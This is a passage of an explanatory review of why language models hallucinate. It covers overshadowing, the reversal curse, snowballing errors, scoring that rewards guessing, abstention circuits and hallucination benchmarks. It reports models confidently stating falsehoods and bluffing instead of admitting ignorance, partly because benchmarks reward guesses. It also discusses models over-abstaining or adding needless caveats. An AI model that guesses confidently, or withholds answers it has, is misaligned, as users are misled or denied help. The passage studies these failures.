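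Ruscio and Thompson propose that the right token gets too little support at the final scoring step. To test this, they increased the part of the model's state that points toward the right token to the level typical of correct answers. The right token then came first in 83–92% of failures in the eight main models, compared with less than 1% after a random change of the same size. Weakening the rival token instead worked in only 3–8% of failures.

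This shows that more support would be enough, but it doesn't explain why that support was missing. The researchers had to know the right answer to make the edit, and the edit worked slightly less often on failures where the right token had been decodable. Even after the edit, the models got the whole answer right in only 31–38% of failures.

Ruscio and Thompson's other experiment gives more evidence about the cause. For 18–45 questions per model, whether the model answered correctly depended only on the layout and instruction line of the prompt. They copied the model's internal state from the successful version into the failing one, about three-quarters of the way through the network. This ranked the right token first in 56–89% of cases, compared with 0–12% when the copied state came from a different question. The successful state contained something specific to the fact in question that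 was missing from the failing state, though the experiment does not show where in the network it arises.

Common tokens also start with an advantage. The average internal state favoured the competing wrong answer in 67–82% of failures, but removing the part of the state linked to token frequency fixed only 2–5% of them. In an earlier version of the paper, Ruscio and Thompson divided models into those that gave the right answer too little support and those that gave the competing answer too much. They withdrew that division after finding that their code had distorted the final scores.

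### Common associations that crowd out rarer ones

When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a model answered "Kim Jong Un", as if the question had not included the word "singer". *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce knowledge overshadowing, in which a common association suppresses a rarer one. (A different team wrote *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*.) Similarly, when asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen chatbot answered with Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian.

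To rule out false training text as a cause, the team trained models from scratch on artificial statements. These came in two groups that shared most of their tokens but had different endings, much like "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day". The common group outnumbered the rare one by between 2 to 1 and 100 to 1. The team measured how often prompts from the rare group produced the common ending, relative to how often prompts from the common group did. This relative rate R followed a logarithmic law:

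R = α log(P / P₀)

Here P is the ratio of common to rare statements, and α and P₀ are constants. Each doubling of P therefore adds the same amount to R. The same law held for model size, and for the length of the whole prompt relative to its distinctive part. Prompt length had a similar effect in an informal test on GPT-4o. The model gave a 0% chance of finding the cat alive when it was asked briefly about a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box. It answered 50%, the standard answer for a cat that starts out alive, when a longer description surrounded the word "dead".

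A model can still have the rarer information when overshadowing occurs. The team compared the model's next-token probabilities for the full prompt with those for a prompt that masked the neglected word, then favoured tokens that the word made more likely. On artificial questions, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 22% to 50% without further training, so the model already had information that it was not using.

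The claim that larger models overshadow more is based on models with at most 13 billion parameters. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) found the same trend after fine-tuning models with up to 7 billion. For larger models, the only evidence is individual examples like the cat.

### Facts learned in one direction

In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked it about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It identified a parent 79% of the time, but identified the child only 33% of the time when given those parents' names.

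Nobody outside OpenAI knew how often each fact had appeared in GPT-4's training text, so Berglund and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". When the training sentences put the description first, as this one does, the model produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the training sentences put the name first, the model never produced the right name from the description, and gave it no higher probability than a random name. Models could reverse a statement that was in the prompt, but not one they had learned in training.

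The likely reason is that next-token prediction trains a model to produce the end of a sentence from its beginning, but not the beginning from the end. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained to fill gaps using the text on both sides, reached about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text twice, once with the word order reversed but names kept intact, and the models did much better on reversed questions.

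The gap is much smaller in later models. In Calderon and colleagues' test, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse, and thinking cut the difference from 9 percentage points to 2. On multiple-choice questions, reversed versions were no harder for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

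Multiple-choice results do not quite show that models now learn both directions from one sentence, because the format lets a model avoid the reversal. If Oasis is one of the options, the model can check where Oasis first played, which is the easier direction. If it thinks before answering, it can do the same by listing candidate bands. Wikipedia facts may also appear in both orders elsewhere in the training text, unlike the invented facts in the 2023 experiment. The newer results do show that the reversal curse causes fewer wrong answers than it did.

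### Expectations that override reasoning

A model can also draw the wrong conclusion even when it has learned every fact it needs. Suppose someone asks a model which physicist made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The answer is Fermi, but the mention of relativity may lead the model to choose Einstein. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* tests for such errors with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, followed by a detail that excludes one. Separate questions check whether the model has learned the facts about each scientist that it needs to apply that detail.

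| Model | Thinking | Wrong choices | Share of wrong choices where the model answered both fact questions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.2% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.6% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.2% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8% | 58% |
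| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3% | 53% |

Knowing the facts still helped a great deal. GPT-5.2 on low thinking chose wrongly on 8% of the questions where it had both facts right, compared with 35% of the others. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight settings produced no errors at all, so the comparison itself was not too hard. The models had trouble recalling the relevant facts while choosing between two names. (Gemini helped to write the questions, which makes its low error rate hard to compare with the rest.)

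The researchers suggest that models make these errors because specific associations from training, such as the link between a person and an award, outweigh the detail that rules out the wrong answer. They could not test this directly because they had no access to the training text. A simple bias toward famous names does not explain the errors, since in all eight settings the models erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one.

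The same study found a similar pattern when the prompt contained everything the model needed. Many models recommend walking when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, which would leave the car at home. On 500 such everyday questions, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek without thinking. Few of these wrong answers contradict a fact in a reference book, but they show that a strong association can lead a model to a wrong answer even when recall is not the problem.

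### Errors that lead to further errors

In 2023, GPT-4 wrongly stated that 9,677 is not a prime number, then incorrectly claimed that 13 × 745 = 9,677 (the product is 9,685). When asked separately whether 13 divides 9,677, it correctly answered no. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named this effect snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. A model makes an early mistake and then produces further false statements that fit it.

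"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 with 500 yes-or-no questions on each of three topics: prime numbers, flight connections, and whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. Both models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time. A model cannot test whether a large number is prime in the single step that produces its first word, so that word is partly a guess, and the explanation then has to support it. For example, GPT-4 supported a wrong "yes" by claiming that John P. Hale, a New Hampshire senator, had attended the University of Pennsylvania, but in a separate session it correctly named Bowdoin.

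When the researchers presented such false claims on their own, ChatGPT rejected 67% and GPT-4 rejected 87%. All the claims were false, so a general tendency to answer "no" would have raised these scores. That tendency would not as easily explain why the models answered every senator question correctly when the prompt told them to think step by step.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, reports that snowballing grows faster in larger models. He had open models from three families write long factual answers, and used a Claude model with web search to check each claim. In the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, a false or unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely to follow another such claim as to follow a supported one. This ratio rose steadily with size, reaching 1.71 at 8 billion parameters. He also measured how much the error rate rose between the start and end of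 an answer. The table gives his results for one set of questions. Its last column applies the relative rise to the starting rate, so it is approximate.

| Qwen3 model size | Error rate at the start | Relative rise by the end | Implied error rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% | 14% | 72% |
| 1.7 billion | 38% | 49% | 57% |
| 4 billion | 27% | 87% | 49% |
| 8 billion | 21% | 97% | 42% |
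| 14 billion | 19% | 82% | 34% |
| 32 billion | 11% | 153% | 28% |

The larger models deteriorate more relative to where they started, but they are still more accurate at both the start and the end of the answer. In percentage points, the error rate rises most for the 4-billion-parameter model. Part of the trend is arithmetic, since an error rate that starts at 63% cannot double. But odds ratios have no such ceiling, and in Chakrabarti's figures for consecutive claims they still rise with model size, from about 1.4 to about 2.4. Even right after an error, the 8-billion model made another one only about half the time, compared with about 80% for the smallest. His claim that bigger models are "less reliable" is therefore true only of how quickly their answers get worse.

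Later claims in an answer might also be wrong because they concern more obscure details. Chakrabarti addressed this by intervening after an error, using a stronger model to steer the next words away from choices on which the two models disagreed to an unusual degree. The intervention kept their average disagreement the same and cut later errors by 35–74%, which supports a causal effect. He treats this reduction as an upper limit on what could be achieved without the stronger model's help.

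The result may not extend to current systems. Chakrabarti tested only models with at most 32 billion parameters, all with thinking switched off. Even among these, the trend had exceptions. On questions drawn from real chat logs, errors rose by 75% over the course of an answer in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but by only 31% in the 14-billion-parameter one.

Thinking may matter more than size. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) inserted errors into the history of a long task and found that models without thinking then made more errors, whatever their size. Qwen3 models with thinking remained stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The task tested carrying out many steps in a row rather than recalling facts, so this is only indirect evidence about fact-conflicting hallucinations. *HalluHard* (2026) is closer to ordinary use. It tested models including Claude Opus 4.5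 and GPT-5.2 in conversations of several turns, and found more hallucinations in later turns as early errors carried forward. Thinking reduced hallucinations, but more thinking did not always reduce them further. Snowballing persisted in leading systems at the start of 2026, but there is no good evidence that it was worse in the largest of them.

### Different remedies for ignorance and failed recall

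If a model never stored a fact, it needs a remedy such as more training text, a larger model or retrieval. If it stored the fact but cannot recall it, making the model larger may do little. In the Gemma 3 family, Calderon and colleagues found that going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut the share of facts the model had not stored from 85% to 23%, while the share it had stored but could not recall without thinking grew to as much as 40%.

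Thinking mainly helps models recall facts they have already stored. In models designed for it, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and only 5–20% of those they had not stored. It helped most with rare facts, which leading models store almost as often as popular ones but recall much less reliably. These results cover facts prominent enough for Wikipedia, so they provide little evidence about facts such as a private person's birthday that appeared once in the training text or never.

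Longer thinking does not reliably reduce hallucinations, however. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that it reduced them in some models, such as Grok-3 mini, and increased them in others, where it could lead to risky attempts at questions the models had previously left unanswered. Even where hallucinations fell, the model may have abstained more often rather than recalled more facts. Choosing the best of many answers is also limited, because some stored answers never appear. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, using the probe to choose among 1,000 answers raised accuracy only from 21% to 24%. Adding the right answer to the list whenever it was missing would have raised it to 32%.

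Retrieval can help in both cases, but the model still has to find the right document and use it correctly. *HalluHard* found that leading models often failed to ground their answers properly even with web search. When a model has neither stored a fact nor found it in a document, it can avoid a false answer only by abstaining.

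## Why do models guess instead of saying they do not know?

Language models often guess because most tests developers use to compare them give no credit for abstaining. A right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked for more context or said it did not know.

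### How ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Ordinary scoring gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with probability p of answering correctly therefore has an expected score of p if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so answering gives a higher expected score whenever p is above zero. For example, a model that guesses 3,650 birthdays it has never seen should get about ten right and 3,640 wrong, which would still put it about ten points ahead of a model that abstains every time.

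Kalai and colleagues proved that when abstaining earns no credit, at least one guess has a higher expected score, however little information a model has about which answers the grader will accept. The list of possible answers is finite and the grader must accept at least one of them, so at least one answer has some chance of earning credit.

The same arithmetic can apply in post-training. Developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many questions and training makes the responses that earned a reward more likely. If only right answers earn a reward, training reinforces lucky guesses but never "I don't know". Public leaderboards influence models less directly, through developers who look at the scores when choosing training data, methods and which model to release.

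Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that nine gave essentially no credit for abstaining. The nine included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, in which models fix faults in real software. On SWE-bench, a model gets the same score for submitting a broken fix as for reporting that it could not find one.

The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user in a meaningful way gets a 3 or 4, and a fair reply with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations gets a 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a false answer even on WildBench.

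Humanity's Last Exam, another of the ten, also reports a calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is a poor measure of hallucination. A model that answers every question wrongly has no calibration error if it states 0% confidence each time.

The survey shows that the incentive was widespread, but it does not show how much of the guessing the incentive causes. Some tests did reward abstention, such as BBQ, a test of social bias in which the right answer to many questions is that the information given is not enough to tell. Kalai and colleagues expect such tests to have little influence as long as the best-known ones reward guessing.

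### Two OpenAI models on the same test

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single right answer. Kalai and colleagues used it to compare two OpenAI models from 2025, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini. They ran the test once with the questions alone and once with a note that only right answers would earn credit.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
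| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told that only right answers count | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told that only right answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. Deducting even a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

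GPT-5-mini was less accurate than o4-mini because it abstained, not because it knew less. When the prompt encouraged it to guess, it overtook o4-mini. The share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points, but only 6 of those points were right answers and 56 were wrong, so fewer than one in ten of the answers it had been withholding would have been right.

The comparison is now out of date, because OpenAI removed o4-mini from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. It also counts against the strongest version of the incentive argument, that developers always choose the model with the highest headline score, because OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on this test than its predecessor.

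### When is an answer worth the risk?

Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with a probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)L

if it answers. This is above zero only when

p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the abstention threshold. The table shows this threshold for four penalties, along with the expected score for answering at 60% confidence.

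| Penalty for an error (L) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score for answering at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

The same answer is therefore worth giving at a penalty of 1 but not at a penalty of 3. Kalai and colleagues trace the idea to 1970 work on pattern recognition, and some school exams also use it. In a multiple-choice test with four options, deducting a third of a point for each error makes a blind guess worth zero points on average.

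An examiner can get the same behaviour by rewarding abstention instead of deducting L points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns t = L/(1 + L). With L = 3, abstaining earns 0.75, so a model that is 60% sure should abstain.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than misstating how many people a lift can carry. For the lift, overestimating the number is worse than underestimating it.

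To apply the rule, a model also needs a reasonable estimate of its own chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues call the goal "behavioral calibration", meaning that the model abstains whenever its confidence is below the target for that situation. This does not require a large model. Their summary for OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can answer that it does not know, while a model that has learned a little must estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

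*Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) objects that a threshold ignores where the rest of a model's probability goes. It compares two models that each give 40% to the right option on a multiple-choice question. The first gives 59% to wrong options and 1% to "I don't know", while the second gives 21% to wrong options and 39% to "I don't know". If each model picks its answer at random according to these probabilities, the first will be wrong almost three times as often as the second. A score based only on the most likely option would be the same for both. The objection matters for measuring how safe a model is, but it does not change the best choice for a model with an accurate estimate of its chance of being right.

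### Stating the penalty in the question

Most benchmarks do not include instructions on how wrong answers will be scored, though examiners normally give students this information. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which put the scoring rule in the question itself. A model can then guess when there is no penalty for errors and hold back when the penalty is high.

An experiment in February 2026 used SimpleQA and four leading models of late 2025 to test whether a developer who looked only at the scores would adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. In this method, the model answers each question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they agree, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains.

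Judging by the published scores, with plain questions the check cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. But it also removed some right answers, so all four models lost accuracy. The table gives the average score per question, first without the check and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Score, stated penalty of 0 | Score, stated penalty of 1 |
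|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the question stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at all four penalties Kalai and colleagues tried (0, 1, 3 and 9). A developer who used open rubrics would therefore adopt the check, although one who judged by accuracy on plain questions would reject it.

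The result at a penalty of 0 came from a different method, so it is less impressive than it looks. Abstaining has no benefit when wrong answers are not penalized, so the model chose the better of its two answers instead. This improves accuracy but does not encourage abstention.

At a penalty of 1, the check would have improved scores even if the question had not mentioned the penalty. When the penalty was applied but not mentioned, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Most of the change in incentive therefore comes from the penalty itself, but announcing it does affect the models' behaviour. Without the check, stating the penalty in the question raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

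The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but they still overestimated their chances of being right and answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

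Kalai and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of open rubrics. Chatbot users rarely say how sure they want the model to be, so a model could learn to follow stated scoring rules in tests and still guess freely in ordinary conversation. Marking plain questions with a hidden penalty would test that behaviour more directly, but then someone has to decide how large the penalty for each error should be.

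### What happens inside a model

Scoring can explain why training favours guesses, but not how a trained model produces them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced part of this process in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. They found a "cannot answer" signal that is active by default, and other parts of the network that suppress it when a name is familiar. This mechanism can fail when a name is common in the training data but the model has not stored the fact in question. For example, a scientist's name might appear in thousands of documents but their birthday in only one.

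Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a network that make it more likely to answer or abstain. They studied ten models with 3–14 billion parameters, using both answerable and unanswerable questions. Some unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with a passage or documents that lacked the necessary information.

They measured each model's preference just before it produced its first token:

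Δ = highest score of any token that begins an answer − highest score of any token that begins an abstention

If Δ is positive, the model leans towards answering; if it is negative, towards abstaining. The sign of Δ matched whether the models answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases. Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions they could not answer. But Δ was still positive for 11–41% of unanswerable questions, depending on the model.

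Δ is a sum of contributions from the network's attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and its feed-forward blocks, which process it at each position. Nguyen and colleagues gave each of these components an adjustable setting that could reduce its output. They tuned all the settings together to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure toward full output for every component and, in a separate run, pressure toward zero output. Most settings moved with the pressure. The few that did not belonged to the components that mattered for the decision, typically about 5% of the total.

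Components that promote answering tended to come earlier in the network than those that promote abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that support for answering builds up first and that the later correction is often too weak to reverse it. To test this, they amplified each group of components up to threefold.

| Change to the model | Answerable questions on which it abstained | Unanswerable questions that it answered |
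|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Amplify components that promote answering | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Amplify components that promote abstention | 41.5% | 19.7% |

The components clearly influence the decision, but amplifying them mostly exchanges one kind of error for the other, much as moving the abstention threshold would. It does not make the models better at distinguishing questions they can answer from those they cannot.

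Multiplying the output of the answer-promoting components by ten almost eliminated abstentions on answerable questions, but multiplying the output of the abstention-promoting components by as much as 1,000 still left many unsupported answers. This supports the idea that the signal for abstaining is weaker than the signal for answering.

Removing the answer-promoting components flipped far more decisions from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than the other way (3.4%), although it should have made the models abstain more often. It also made Δ much worse at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones. These components apparently help the model to distinguish the two kinds of question, so describing them as a push towards answering is too simple.

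Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small classifier on the contributions of the components they had identified to decide whether to answer. It chose correctly 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models themselves. A similar classifier that used randomly chosen components did no better than the models, but an existing method that uses the whole internal state reached about 79%. Most of the gain came from fewer needless abstentions, which fell from 32% to 13% of answerable questions. The overall accuracy implies that unsupported answers fell only from about 30% to 25%.

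These results apply only indirectly to fact-conflicting hallucinations. The question of who Afonso II's mother was has an answer, and Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions. Many of their unanswerable questions also tested whether the model could recognize that the supplied text did not contain the answer, so a wrong attempt could be an input-conflicting hallucination instead. The experiments do show that a model can guess even when it has internal information indicating that it should abstain.

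### How developers rank wrong answers and missing ones

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In the version of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

One example in the guidance concerns an MD5 hash, a string of characters that a program computes from a piece of text. The model is unlikely to have memorised the hash of the word "gremlin", so if a user asks for it, the model should say that it is not sure and recommend a tool that can compute it. Giving a wrong hash with "I believe" in front of it breaks the guidance, and giving one without any qualification is worse.

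Kalai and colleagues call OpenAI's ranking vague because it orders outcomes without specifying how much worse one is than another. Any penalty above zero fits the order, so the abstention threshold could be close to 0% or close to 100%. OpenAI partly fills this gap with written guidance, telling models to express uncertainty when this would or should change what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake could cause serious harm.

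The ranking also includes hedged answers, which the simple threshold leaves out. Suppose, for illustration, that a confident answer scores 1 if right and −3 if wrong, while a hedged answer scores 0.8 if right and −1 if wrong. When a model is 60% sure, the expected score is −0.6 for a confident answer, 0 for abstaining and 0.08 for a hedged answer. Hedging is the best choice here between about 56% and 91% confidence. This only works if readers treat a hedged answer with more caution than a confident one.

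In at least one evaluation, Anthropic has used a more precise scale, a "net score" that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. It appears in the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Kalai and colleagues note that this scoring rewards guessing only when confidence is above 50%. They consider it better than ordinary accuracy but not suitable for every situation.

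Such rankings describe what developers want, which may differ from what their models do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as partly a target. OpenAI also continues to revise it. According to the release notes, the August 2026 revision clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

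Ranking wrong answers as worse than no answer is different from ranking factual errors as worse than other hallucinations. OpenAI's ranking would apply equally to a wrong answer about a document the user supplied.

### The cost of abstaining too often

A model that abstained on every question would never state a falsehood, but it would be useless. It would score zero at any penalty, whereas the four leading models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. Its hallucination rate would also be zero, because that rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly. A low hallucination rate is therefore good only if the model also answers a reasonable number of questions correctly.

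A model that abstains can withhold correct answers. The scores that Kalai and colleagues report imply that Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the plain SimpleQA questions. When the prompt told it to guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so roughly a quarter of the answers it had withheld would have been right. Withholding them makes sense if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. It makes less sense if the harm is less than about a third of the benefit, for example when the user wants a lead to follow up and can easily check it.

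In its guidance, OpenAI also treats some abstentions as failures. On a difficult mathematics problem, it counts "This question is too hard for me" as a violation, but treats several honest attempts followed by an admission of failure as only a minor problem. Under the same guidance, a model that cannot read the label in a blurry photograph of a pill bottle should ask for the name of the medicine instead of guessing that it is ibuprofen or just refusing to answer.

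Users also push developers to make models abstain and hedge less. OpenAI said its March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and that the changes reflected user feedback. Answers are more useful without needless caveats, but a guess that loses a justified caveat looks like an established fact.

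## How often do current models contradict established knowledge?

On one demanding test of factual recall in late 2026, four leading models gave false answers to between about 2% and 21% of the questions. The models had no web access, and the testers had removed questions that had become too easy. Error rates in everyday use are harder to measure, because tests of public chatbots mostly use topics that are likely to cause mistakes.

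### Why the test needs outside facts

A test of factual accuracy consists of questions, a reference answer for each, and a rule for deciding whether a model's answer matches. The reference answers take the most work. As *Drowzee* points out, testers can find input-conflicting and context-conflicting hallucinations by checking the text for consistency, but finding fact-conflicting ones requires an outside source that someone has to keep up to date.

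Some researchers have tried to detect hallucinations without an outside source by checking whether a model's answers are consistent. SelfCheckGPT asks the same question several times and treats disagreement between the answers as a sign of hallucination. Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, tested it on ChatGPT's false answer to a legal question. ChatGPT mostly repeated the same falsehood, so SelfCheckGPT gave the answer a hallucination score of only 0.1.

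Yang and colleagues' method, MetaQA, has the model rephrase its answer and also negate it, then judge each version separately. A model that rejects a rephrasing of its answer, or accepts the negation, has probably made something up. MetaQA gave the legal answer the maximum score of 1.0, but it was still far from reliable. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, its F1 score was 0.435, compared with 0.205 for SelfCheckGPT. F1 combines the share of hallucinations a method catches with the share of its alarms that are right, and a perfect score is 1. Self-checks can flag suspicious answers, but Yang and colleagues still needed reference answers to measure how well the two methods worked.

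### Deriving new questions from known facts

People usually write test questions by hand, which is slow, and the answers can go out of date. *Drowzee* describes a tool of the same name that generates them automatically. It first collects simple facts from Wikipedia and stores them as relations between named things, such as bigger(horse, cat). It then applies five kinds of logical rule to derive new facts. One of them covers relations that carry over from one pair to the next:

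bigger(X, Z) follows from bigger(X, Y) and bigger(Y, Z)

If an elephant is bigger than a horse, and a horse is bigger than a cat, then an elephant is bigger than a cat. Another rule reverses the relation, so a cat is smaller than an elephant. The derived facts are true whenever the original ones are. Templates turn each derived fact into questions with known answers, so nobody has to write the questions by hand. The answer is "yes" if the question agrees with the fact and "no" if it contradicts it.

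The tool's developers illustrate the method with the Nobel Prize in Literature, which the songwriter Bob Dylan won in 2016 and the novelist Haruki Murakami has never won. A direct question about either man needs no reasoning, and the developers found that such questions often fail to reveal hallucinations. A rule can instead check whether the two men have won any of the same awards by comparing their lists of awards. To answer that question, a model has to recall what each man has won and compare the lists correctly. A model that credits Murakami with the 2016 prize, the paper's example of a hallucination, would wrongly answer "yes".

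A model can also get a yes-or-no question right by luck, or for a bad reason. It might correctly answer that an elephant is bigger than a cat, but justify this by saying that cats are bigger than horses. Drowzee therefore requires a justification, extracts its main elements and the relations between them, and flags the answer if this structure is too dissimilar to the correct derivation. This catches lucky guesses, but it could also penalise a model that reaches the right answer through different but valid reasoning.

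In 2024, the testing tool Drowzee flagged between 24.7% and 59.8% of answers as hallucinations, across six models and nine subject areas. Developers have since replaced those models, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. Reasoning failures were the largest cause of the errors, and the models had particular trouble with questions about time and unfamiliar knowledge. A test made of logical derivations is bound to find many reasoning failures, so this ranking may not hold for ordinary questions. But the result fits the later experiment in which models confused Fermi with Einstein despite knowing the relevant facts about both.

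### What a 59% hallucination rate means

The most useful current figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the test has 3,000 questions on business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Each model answers each question once, in its own words and without tools such as web search. The company keeps the questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train models on them.

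Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, defines accuracy as the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate leaves those questions out:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

Suppose a model with a hallucination rate of 59% answers 65 of 100 questions correctly. The rate applies only to the other 35 questions, so the model gets about 21 of them wrong and gives a partial answer or abstains on the remaining 14. About 21% of all its responses are therefore false. Among the 86 full answers, about 24% are false.

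That example is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's real results. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, reports a hallucination rate of 59% for the model. It ranks the model's accuracy second to Claude Fable 5.2's but doesn't give a percentage. The other three rows of the table use October results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). "Effort" is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers.

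| Model | Effort | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | False answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | At least about 65% | 59% | At most about 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | About 65% | 50% | About 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 58% | 11% | About 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 48% | 4% | About 2 |

Opus 5.5's accuracy can be calculated from its hallucination rate and its net score of 48 (right answers minus wrong ones, per 100 questions). Astra ranks above Opus 5.5 for accuracy, so it must have answered at least about 65% of the questions correctly.

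These four models rank in the same order by hallucination rate and by number of false answers, but the two measures can produce different rankings. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and gets six of the other ten wrong has a hallucination rate of 60%. A model that answers only 20 correctly and gets 16 of the other 80 wrong has a rate of 20%, yet it gives ten more false answers. Because the rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, it doesn't measure how often a user will receive a false answer.

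Higher accuracy did not mean fewer false answers in this test. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of only 46, which implies about 22 false answers per 100 questions. Argon had the same net score, although its accuracy was 20 percentage points lower, because it almost never gave a false answer. Users might prefer Fable 5.1 if they can check the answers, and Argon otherwise.

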